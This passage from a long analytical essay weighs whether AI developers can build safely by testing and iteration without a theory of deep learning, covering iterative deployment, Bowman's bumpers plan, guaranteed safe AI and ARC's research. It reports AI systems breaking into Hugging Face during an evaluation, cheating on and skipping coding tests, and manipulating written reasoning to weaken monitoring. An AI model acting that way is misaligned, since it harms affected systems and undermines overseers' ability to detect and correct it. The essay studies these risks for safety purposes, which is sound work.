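A randomised trial makes this possible. Chance decides which patients get the drug, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a large difference in outcome is probably due to the drug. Rare harms are harder to find. If none of n patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases therefore cannot rule out a side effect that harms one patient in 1,000, or 1,000 people among a million users. Regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval for this reason. Merck withdrew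 the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Patients and doctors accept the drug approval system because exposure grows in steps, volunteers consent, and the regulator who makes the decision does not sell the drug. The drug on sale is also the one that doctors tested. AI companies widen access in steps too, but they largely decide on release themselves. They also replace their models within months, and some of the evidence about the old model does not apply to the new one.

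### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of the approach iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and using the results to correct them and their safeguards. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. OpenAI thought people should encounter such systems gradually and work out what they want from the technology while the stakes are fairly low.

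OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives fuller reasons by contrasting two ways AGI might arrive. If it came in a single jump, developers could only practise for that moment by treating today's weaker systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it took this view in 2019, when it held back GPT-2, a language model that is weak by present standards, for fear of misuse. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, the current system is the best source of lessons about the next, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

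The doctrine is more cautious than that phrase suggests. OpenAI warns against assuming that lessons from one model or training method will hold for another. It relies on several layers of safeguards, all of which would have to fail for an incident to occur. It also foresees cases where it would give a model only to trusted users, or release the tools a model invents but keep the model private. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) cites the company's experience with a long-running internal model as further support for the doctrine.

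Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI released GPT-2 during 2019 in successively larger versions, which looks much like iterative deployment. Brundage's more important objection concerned the burden of proof. He thought the company's new account tilted it towards releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A policy of learning from release does not settle how much evidence of safety a company should have first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that a decent chance of human extinction is a reason to wait.

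OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now holds a more anxious version of the view. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he describes AI as "grown more than designed" and large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Nobody at OpenAI has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise what they have learned to new situations, and he doubts that anyone will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that, for now, being able to check whether alignment methods have worked is arguably more important than the methods themselves.

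Pachocki also makes a good argument for building, which is that much of the progress in alignment has come from work on more capable models. An important example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers inspect the reasoning a model writes while working on a problem. Nobody could have tried it on models that did not reason in writing. Researchers who waited for a theory before building models that reason in writing would have gone without one of their main tools for studying them.

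But he expects further jumps in ability over the next few years, at least as large as the recent ones, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption of smooth progress behind iterative deployment. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Someone can consistently believe that developers have to learn by building and that they are building too fast.

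### Resilience in place of prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the economy as electricity did, over decades and with people still in control. They want regulators to fill the gaps the market leaves. If they are right, the lack of a design theory for models matters less, because most of the protection against harm will come from outside the model.

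Narayanan and Kapoor's first reason is that a model often lacks the context needed to determine whether a request is harmful. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or for fraud. Even a perfect theory of the model's behaviour would not supply that context. They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive, in email filters, browser protections and staff training.

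They also think AI catastrophes are mostly unpredictable. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game, but there is no comparable record or precise model for AI catastrophes. Policies that depend on identifying the risks in advance therefore suit AI badly. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from unforeseen shocks. Their examples include early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and help for people who defend computer systems.

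Resilience takes time to build, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow adoption to provide that time. They surveyed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or pricing insurance, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took over twenty years to develop because each stage of road testing had to be safe enough to permit the next. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will treat other AI in the same way and let a system make important decisions only after it has done well on lesser ones. If so, a system that followed orders so literally that it was dangerous would fail long before anyone gave it much power.

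One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples points to a weakness in this argument. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to show why cautious institutions avoid complicated models, but hospitals had adopted it based on tests that turned out to be misleading.

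Writing about ordinary software in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, Nancy Leveson (1994) attributed the small number of computer-related accidents up to then to engineers' restraint in letting computers control dangerous equipment. She noted that such uses were increasing dramatically. If the good record depended on that restraint, it is poor evidence of what will happen when engineers are less restrained.

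Competition can weaken error correction. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats and early aviation among the industries in which companies skimped on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They think regulation can do the same for AI, and they see encouraging signs in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads and its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. They contrast this with social media, where regulators have been slow to act and researchers still cannot agree on what harm the products have done. A car crash is easy to attribute to a faulty car. Trial and error works well when people can see the mistakes, but some uses of AI will be more like social media, with harms that are hard to identify.

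Events in 2026 challenged a different part of the argument, Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks lie mainly in its deployment and not in its development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer had adopted them. Hugging Face's defences still mattered, as advocates of resilience would expect, but hospitals' and banks' caution in adopting AI gives no protection from a model that does harm while its developers are testing it.

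### The bumpers plan, step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI models as an engineering problem for developers to handle during development and use. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, described how this might work in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), a personal essay about a strategy that was already guiding major parts of the company's safety research. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman does not count on developers to aim well, and wants them to be able to notice a bad throw and correct it. The plan has seven steps:

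1. Developers start with a pretrained model.
2. They post-train it to be helpful, honest and harmless, using present methods.
3. At several points they audit it for misalignment in many ways at once. They might examine its internal workings, for example, or prompt it outside the usual format of user and assistant.
4. If they find a warning sign, they look for its approximate cause. They can read the logs of reinforcement learning, search the training data and test copies of the model saved at different stages.
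5. They rewind the post-training as far as necessary, change whatever seems responsible and train again.
6. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why.
7. They release the model gradually, to their own staff as well as to outsiders, and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends them back to the fourth step.

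The plan differs from retraining until something passes because it includes a search for the cause. Bowman asks for enough of a diagnosis to treat the problem rather than just hide its first symptom, but he does not require a full theory of what went wrong. In his example from Anthropic's own work, partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and the company reduced the cheating by adjusting its post-training. Bowman admits that the released model still looked for shortcuts, which could make it frustrating to program with.

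The plan depends on four premises. The first is that ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model, since otherwise there would be no need for bumpers. The second is that existing methods can align a model well enough, at least in good conditions. The third is that if a model is misaligned enough to do irreparable harm, some known technique will probably reveal it in time. The fourth is that alignment theory is out of reach in the short term, so nobody will soon be able to predict reliably whether a particular attempt will succeed. Bowman would prefer to have such a theory, but he expects that companies will not wait for it because they face competition and little regulation. He also expects developers' knowledge to look more like today's machine-learning engineering than like aerospace engineering.

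The approach depends mainly on detecting misalignment. As evidence that this can be done, Bowman cites a trial in which several independent auditing methods revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary tests of its behaviour did not readily show, though he calls the conditions relatively favourable. He adds that Anthropic had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is limited evidence, because a case that escaped every test and had not yet done visible harm would not have been counted. He also wants researchers to build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past all the bumpers. A model that got through would reveal a gap, but catching every model they tried would prove little, since models can be misaligned in so many ways.

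Bowman thought that a model would find it very hard to evade every check. It would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, hide them from tools that inspect its internal workings, and tell real opportunities from staged ones with little ability to reason except in writing. That last obstacle has since shrunk. Pachocki reports that newer models are much smarter even without written reasoning, and better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that the company can rely less and less on monitoring that reasoning.

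### How repeated testing changes the odds

The loop can also undermine its own tests, as Bowman acknowledges. Each time developers see a warning sign, change the training and try again, they select for models that pass. Some will pass because they are well aligned, but others will pass because they have flaws the tests cannot detect.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share b of attempts produces a bad model, and that the tests miss a bad model with probability m. Suppose also that good models always pass, and that the attempts are independent of one another, with b and m staying the same throughout. Then a share 1 − b of all attempts is good and passes, while a share bm is bad and passes anyway. If developers accept the first model that passes, the probability that it is bad is

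bm / ((1 − b) + bm)

If b = 0.9 and m = 0.05, then out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are good and all of them pass. The other 900 are bad, and 45 of those also pass. So 45 of the 145 models that pass, or 31%, are bad. The table compares this with two other cases. All the values are illustrative, since nobody knows b or m for a real model.

| Share of attempts that are bad (b) | Chance that tests miss a bad model (m) | Chance that the accepted model is bad | Average attempts before one passes |
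|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 31% | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 82% | 1.8 |

Tests that catch 95% of bad models can therefore leave a risk of 1% or of 31%, depending on how good the training was. Poor tests also end the process sooner. When the tests miss half of all bad models, developers need fewer than two attempts on average and see few warning signs. Bowman hopes that the loop will finish after a reasonably small number of rounds, but a quick finish could mean either that the training was good or that the tests were bad.

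Repeated failures should make developers less confident in the next model that passes. Suppose the developers initially think that b, the share of their attempts that produce a bad model, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, and that m, the chance that a bad model passes the tests, is 0.05. If their first model passes, the chance that it is bad is about 6%. If three models fail and the fourth passes the same tests, the chance that the fourth is bad is about 29%, because the failures make it very likely that most of their attempts are bad.

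Real attempts are not independent, because diagnosis is meant to improve the next attempt. If it lowers b from 0.9 to 0.5 while m stays at 0.05, the risk falls from 31% to about 5%. But a repair that teaches the model to pass a test without removing the fault raises m. If m rose to 0.5 as b fell to 0.5, the risk would be 33%, cancelling the benefit of better training. Good models also sometimes fail the tests. If the tests wrongly rejected one good model in five, the original 31% would become 36%.

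Bowman's remedy is to use many bumpers that work in different ways. If their misses were independent, six tests that each miss half of all bad models would together miss 1.6% of them, and the risk would be about 12% even with b at 0.9. If all six missed the same models, they would be no better than one test, and the risk would return to 82%. He suggests that developers with excellent versions of all his proposed checks might run the loop thousands of times without making the checks much less reliable, but that with only two or three checks and bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many. As the rounds mount up, he would like developers to add new checks, because earlier rounds could not have selected for models that evade them.

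He also limits the plan to models at about the level of human experts. He expects alignment to become harder and the tests less trustworthy once systems reason far better than people, and he hopes that human-level models will by then be doing much of the safety research. Models may already be close to that limit in some abilities. On Jaffe and Sherburn's research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power more efficiently than the best experts, and Pachocki describes current models as becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems.

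## The case that building without a theory is unsafe

Bowman's plan for catching misaligned models works only if developers notice one in time and can try again. Critics of trial and release accept much of his description of the work but think developers might not get a second attempt with a sufficiently capable model.

### Five premises

The strongest version of the critics' argument has five premises:

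1. Training determines what a model becomes. Developers set the conditions and do not write the result.
2. Developers cannot read a model's future behaviour from its parameters or calculate it from the choices they made.
3. Tests show how a model behaves in conditions like those of the test.
4. A highly capable model will meet conditions that no test covered, including some that its own abilities create.
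5. Some failures in those conditions would be impossible to undo.

By this argument, anyone who builds such a model by trial and release risks irreversible harm, and can't calculate the risk beforehand or use the failure to do better next time.

Many defenders of trial and release accept the first three premises. Pachocki says much the same about how models come to be, and Bowman assumes that nobody will soon have a theory that predicts whether an alignment attempt will succeed. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but he is still very worried about future ones.

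In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles and its test driver never has to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is a little generous, because by the 3/n rule used for drug trials, ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without an intervention. Either way, the figure applies only to similar roads and traffic. If human drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars once they got used to them, the earlier test results would be a poor guide. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unfamiliar situations by changing the world it works in, so they think developers should assume that conditions will shift.

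The main disagreement is about how different the untested conditions will be, and whether people could recover from a failure in them. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on lessons from one model mostly carrying over to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cautious institutions to keep unproven systems away from important decisions. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, agrees that progress may be continuous but does not find this reassuring. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he argues that a model that tries to take over a government could simply be a more capable version of one that hacks into Hugging Face to raise its score. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term.

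Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the risk is unknown, not that it is high. To conclude that nobody should build such a model, a critic needs either a reason to expect the worst or a rule that puts the burden of proof on the builder. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for the rule. They think developers of models above some level of capability should have to demonstrate safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do.

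The case for a design theory draws on evidence from civil engineering. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers gained a deeper theory. Better materials and inspection presumably helped too. The drop is good evidence for the value of a design theory, but the figures also show a society learning by trial and error at a high failure rate. Society could tolerate this because each failure was local, as with steamboat boilers.

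### "Grown, not crafted"

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe AI as "grown, not crafted". Few researchers would dispute that description, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from it that a powerful model will probably end up with aims only loosely related to its training.

People who argue that building without a theory is unsafe usually compare training to natural selection, which favoured humans who left descendants but produced humans who like ice cream. Critics reply that selection acted on the genes that build a brain, and the brain then did its own learning. They say training, which adjusts a model's parameters directly, is more like a person learning to like ice cream by eating it. Defenders of the analogy say it shows only that selecting for a result need not produce something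 that wants that result. That weaker point is hard to deny, since OpenAI's coding models learned to skip the tests they were supposed to pass. But it doesn't indicate how far a model's aims will stray, or whether developers could correct them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers would recognise trouble in time. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the book's online supplement, tells the story of the *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull that OceanGate used to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. When people objected that the hull would fail, the company answered that acoustic sensors and strain gauges would give warning. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate treated this as an emergency. After a few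 more successful deep dives, the *Titan* imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that measurements are of little use without a theory of which readings are dangerous. They think AI developers are worse off than OceanGate was. In laboratory experiments, researchers have sometimes induced models to try to kill their operators, and nobody can tell how much of this behavior is strategy and how much is a model playing the part of a dangerous AI.

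The story doesn't fit their argument perfectly, because outside experts did foresee the danger. In 2018 OceanGate fired its director of marine operations, who had called the design unsafe and refused to authorise crewed tests until someone scanned the hull for flaws. The company mainly lacked a willingness to listen and a rule, fixed in advance, for when to stop diving. Engineers can set such a rule with very little theory if they can crush a few hulls and note the readings just before each one fails. The comparison holds in that nobody could safely do the equivalent with a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people.

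Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that having several plans for alignment makes success likely, because all the plans can fail for the same reason. If six plans each had an independent 20% chance of working, there would be a 74% chance that at least one worked. But six medieval recipes for turning lead into gold had no chance, because every alchemist lacked the same knowledge of atoms. Rahimi used the word "alchemy" to complain about wasted effort, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares use it to predict that every current plan will fail.

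Christiano agrees that existing methods might all fail together, but he puts the chance that they break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. He also thinks developers might apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover, even if they could work in principle. In *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Nobody has a tested model of how alignment methods fail, so these estimates are informed opinion, as is Yudkowsky and Soares's much gloomier view.

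### Obstacles to making AI a science

Soares has argued that AI used to be a science because researchers were trying to work out how thinking works, and that most developers have since stopped trying. He would like AI to become a science again but sees three obstacles.

One argument is that knowledge useful for aligning a model is also useful for making it more capable. Someone who understands a model well enough to redirect it will also see where it is inefficient, and will probably see that first. Alignment could therefore always lag behind the capabilities that alignment research helps to create.

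The second obstacle is that regulators would struggle to tell real solutions from false ones. One company might report that its model rarely says anything offensive, another that its model failed a test of deception, and a third that it has set AIs to inform on one another. Without an accepted theory, an official has little basis for deciding which of them may proceed. Soares suggests some signs of real understanding, such as writing small programs by hand that do things only trained networks can do now, or identifying a model's odd weaknesses before anyone finds them by accident.

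Finally, even a good theory can fail the first time it matters. Soares imagines testing whether Bob would make a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of his town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. A theory of how Bob thinks might help predict that, but it would be new and untested in a situation where he has real power. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for two centuries, but it would misdirect a probe travelling near the speed of light, and a satellite navigation system built on it alone would drift by up to 10 kilometres a day.

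These obstacles are nearly as much of a problem for someone who wants a theory as for someone who relies on tests. If understanding AI better makes it more dangerous before making it safer, and if new theories often fail on first use, then a theory would not be enough. Soares accepts this, and his first choice is to stop building such systems and look for other ways to get the same benefits.

Some readers thought Soares had the history backwards. One compared his account to saying that aerodynamics was a science until people started building aeroplanes. Early AI researchers had hardly any capable systems on which to test their ideas, while today's researchers can run thousands of experiments on systems that write and reason. Soares's defenders answered that the field still cannot predict or explain, even inelegantly, what a particular model does, and that it resembles ancient medicine more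 than modern chemistry. Studying real systems is better science than theorising without them, but it does not always produce reliable knowledge quickly, since doctors treated patients for thousands of years before medicine had much of it.

Another objection is more damaging to Soares's argument because it concerns how much understanding safety requires. Predicting that a network will behave well in new conditions may be much easier than understanding it well enough to rewrite it as tidy code. There could be a theory of a network's large-scale properties that leaves out most of the detail, just as the formula for a joist's sag leaves out the atoms in the wood.

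Developers can inspect every parameter of an AI model, as Simon and colleagues point out, and researchers can gradually get better at summarising them. The phrase "black box" makes this possibility easy to miss. In *We have no science of safe AI*, a report from the think tank International Center for Future Generations, Janků, Reddel and colleagues partly blame AI's "black box architecture" for the difficulty of predicting its behaviour.

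In its main argument, which does not depend on the phrase, the think tank adapts car safety standards. These rate a hazard by its severity, its likelihood and how well someone could control it.

The harm from advanced AI could be very large, but nobody can estimate its likelihood well, and there is no standard measure of control. Regulators therefore cannot say how safe is safe enough. They also cannot borrow the safety standard for each use, because the same model may draft poems and help test medicines. Janků and colleagues would instead base the standard on what a model can do, regardless of how it is used.

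*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* recommends that developers build safety cases from four arguments, used in turn as models improve. At first a developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, and later that strong controls would prevent one. After that, the developer must argue that the model is trustworthy even though it could do great harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Tests can support claims about inability and controls reasonably well. The lack of a theory is most serious for trustworthiness, because that is a claim about what a model would do in situations nobody has tried.

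### Wheat, horses and hybrid maize

Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, argues that AI belongs with the plants and animals that humans have shaped to suit their needs. People who use AI through an app tend to think of it as a machine. Engineers build a car from parts and can explain why each one is there. Nobody designed dogs that way, but Ruby's definition of technology includes dogs, though not wolves.

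Products bred without a theory can be very dependable when conditions are favourable. Farmers relied on wheat and horses for thousands of years before anyone had heard of genes. Each generation differed little from the last, farmers kept the stock that had served them well, and a bad horse could ruin one farm at most. Conditions are less favourable for AI, because companies replace their models within months and copies of a single model serve millions of people.

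Modern crops are a closer match. By 1970 most American hybrid maize carried a trait that spared seed producers the work of removing tassels by hand. Plants with the trait were especially vulnerable to a new strain of fungus, and when it spread, the country lost about 15% of its crop. Years of good harvests had given growers little warning, because the new strain had not been present. They recovered quickly by returning to older kinds of seed. A misaligned AI might be harder to replace, since it could have reasons to resist.

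### Systems that come with a proof

Some critics want AI to come with a guarantee more like the one a joist has. Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals with three components:

- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

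Without a world model, a verifier can check only the relation between inputs and outputs. It could prove that a chatbot never prints a certain word, but not that it never gives harmful advice, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and what happens next. "Harmful" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers already write specifications for narrower systems, such as a robot that must avoid collisions, and prove that the controller meets them.

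A guarantee of this kind is only as good as its world model. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If a verifier proves that a system is safe in the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed figure is only 37%. To guarantee 99% for the same number of steps, ε could be no more than about 0.00001.

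Sceptics say the world is too complex for any model to be that accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can predict the world well enough to do so, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose a part of the world that is easy to predict, while a proof of safety has to cover everything the system might do. Their stronger reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can check them.

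Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the verifier to check the system against all of them. A wider range makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain, and a strict enough verifier might approve only systems that do very little.

Dalrymple directs a programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought general models would soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes the new goal as a free toolkit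 with which "fleets of AI agents" can produce formally verified products. The first focus is cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

The programme has thus moved from proving things about an AI towards proving things about what it makes. The original proposal allowed for this, because a verifier can check a program without knowing how the AI that wrote it works. The approach suits products with a clear specification. It offers much less protection against an agent that works on its own for days, whose "product" includes every action it takes.

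### Why written code is easier

Proofs about ordinary software already work in practice. Dalrymple says in his interview with ARIA that DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed a decade ago that formally verified software can be made meaningfully secure. He thinks AI may now make such proofs faster and cheaper to produce. Proofs are attractive because they can establish that a program is correct in every case, not just in the cases someone thought to test.

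A short proof can cover an enormous number of inputs. For example, a program might read item i from a list of n items only if i is at least 0 and less than n. Any item it reads must then exist. This reasoning holds for every possible i, so nobody has to test each value.

Several things make such proofs possible. "Never read outside the list" is an exact requirement, and the rules of the programming language define exactly what each instruction does, so the specification and the world model are nearly ready-made. Programmers also divide code into parts with separate jobs, which a prover can handle one at a time. If a bug makes a proof impossible, a programmer can fix the code and try the proof again.

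A trained network is also a program with exact rules, but training does not ensure that its parts have separate functions. Many networks are made of units that compute max(0, z), so each unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the whole network reduces to a simple linear formula. But a network with 16 such units that reads ten numbers in turn makes 160 on-or-off choices, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, or about 10⁴⁸. A prover has to account for all of them, even though most never occur. If the proof fails, developers have no faulty line to patch, so they have to retrain the network and start again.

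Even if someone overcame all this for a language model, they would still need an exact statement of what the model must never do and a world model that covers the people who use it. A proof that a program never reads outside a list avoids both problems because it concerns only the program.

### Explaining a network without running it

ARC wants to use a network's parameters to estimate how often it will do something, which is a weaker goal than a proof. For example, suppose a single unit outputs max(0, z), where z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Someone who did not know the formula could estimate the average by drawing random values of z, but would need about 340,000 draws to bring the standard error down to 0.001.

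*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for whole networks. Its method starts from a bell curve of inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution. It tracks averages, how units vary together and, for greater accuracy, how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. This matters for safety because a developer who relies on sampling might need billions of runs to see a one-in-a-billion failure once.

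However, Wu and colleagues used untrained networks with random parameters. The Alignment Research Center writes in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that good estimates are difficult even for tiny trained networks, and that it is starting with random networks in the hope of building up to trained ones.

Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, gives a sense of how far researchers are from understanding large models. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and it picks out the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. They also studied a network with 432 parameters, the one with 10⁴⁸ possible patterns, which does the same for ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 units compute and used the idea to design a somewhat larger network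 by hand that scores 99%. By Soares's standard, this shows some real understanding. But they could not calculate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as they could measure it by running the network, and a model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times as large.

ARC hopes eventually to follow a powerful model's training and record structure as it forms. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains that researchers would use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, without waiting for an example of one, and then train the model to lower the estimate. Christiano says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives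 that less than even odds.

People probably couldn't read these explanations. Christiano gives the example of a chess program that deliberately plays badly in some games. ARC's method would estimate a lower chance of the program winning those games, without ever reporting that the program isn't trying.

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that alignment is partly a matter of what people want and what happens to them, so no account of a model's parameters could settle which behaviour counts as aligned. Christiano responds by asking a question with a definite outcome, such as how likely it is that an incident would look horribly wrong if someone investigated it. He concedes that this fails if the AI can fool the investigators, and that even a better version of the question would be "far from bulletproof". ARC's estimates therefore face the same difficulty as guaranteed safe AI, because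 both require someone to define the failure before anyone can calculate its probability.

One critic of the plan, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, has written three posts on obstacles to finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. Hilton (2025) recommends them in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He regards it as a backup in case existing methods break down, and he expects AI companies to go on building in the meantime.

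## The case that a theory of deep learning is forming

ARC's researchers want to estimate what a particular network will do. Other researchers hope for a broader theory of how networks in general learn. Simon and colleagues, fourteen researchers at Berkeley, Harvard, New York University and other universities and institutes, made the case for such a theory in April 2026 and revised it in November.

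Simon and colleagues call the theory "learning mechanics". Mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects, and in training the gradient acts as the force that moves the model's parameters. They want to predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, without tracking individual parameters, just as physicists can describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without following every molecule.

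They set seven aims for the theory. It should be fundamental, starting from the equations of training and eventually deriving its own assumptions from them. It should be mathematical, and predictive enough for simple experiments to test it. It should cover the training process, the network's internal workings and its final parameters in one comprehensive account, yet still be intuitive. It should also be useful, and they hope it will greatly reduce hyperparameter tuning, provide tools for predicting the effect of a dataset, and give safety work rigorous foundations. Finally, it should be humble, with clear limits like those of the formula for a joist's sag.

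The theory is far from useful in this sense. Simon and colleagues concede that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", but they argue that pieces of a theory now exist and have enough in common to suggest that the rest will follow.

### Five lines of evidence

Some simplified networks have exact solutions. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds, with no nonlinear step such as max(0, z). Andrew Saxe and colleagues worked out in 2014 how such a network learns from a suitable starting point. The task splits into separate patterns, and in a network with two layers the learned strength a of each pattern grows as

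da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where s is the pattern's strength in the data and t is training time. Suppose every pattern starts at a = 0.001. A pattern with s = 4 is half learned at t = 1.04, when a pattern with s = 1 has reached less than 1% of its final strength. The weaker pattern is half learned only at t = 3.45. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, but nobody has derived this for a language model.

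As further evidence, Simon and colleagues note that networks often become easier to analyse when treated as infinitely large. Very wide networks can train in two ways, depending on the scale of their output. In the "lazy" regime, each parameter hardly moves, and the tiny changes add up to better answers without altering the network's internal features. In the "rich" regime, the features adapt to the data. The difference also appears in small networks. In one experiment, a network with 200 units learned to imitate another network. When researchers multiplied its output by 0.1, its units turned towards the features the other network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the units barely moved, although the loss still fell.

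Simple empirical laws are a third line of evidence. The best known are scaling laws for the loss, but another law concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current parameters. If the loss is a simple bowl with curvature k, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηk. The steps converge only if k is below 2/η, which is 100 when η = 0.02. At k = 90 the multiplier is −0.8, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends closer to it. At k = 110 it is −1.2, so each step ends farther away.

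Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that, in real networks, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. Theorists later showed that training does not diverge at that point because the overshooting pushes the parameters towards flatter regions. Their equations closely match measured training runs, but the fullest results are for training that uses the entire dataset at every step, whereas developers of language models use a small batch.

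Theorists have also learned how some hyperparameters depend on one another. Under plain gradient descent, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps produces almost the same training run. Language models usually train with Adam, which adjusts the step for each parameter separately. For Adam, theory predicts that the learning rate should rise with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate.

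Different networks also often learn much the same thing. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If the data largely determine what a network learns, a theory may not have to treat each architecture separately. Researchers have also found similar internal representations in networks trained on different tasks, though the degree of similarity depends heavily on how they measure it.

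Some of these results are impressively exact, but most describe simplified networks or properties averaged over a whole model. Hugging Face's team could not have used any of them to predict whether grouped-query attention would hurt SmolLM3.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

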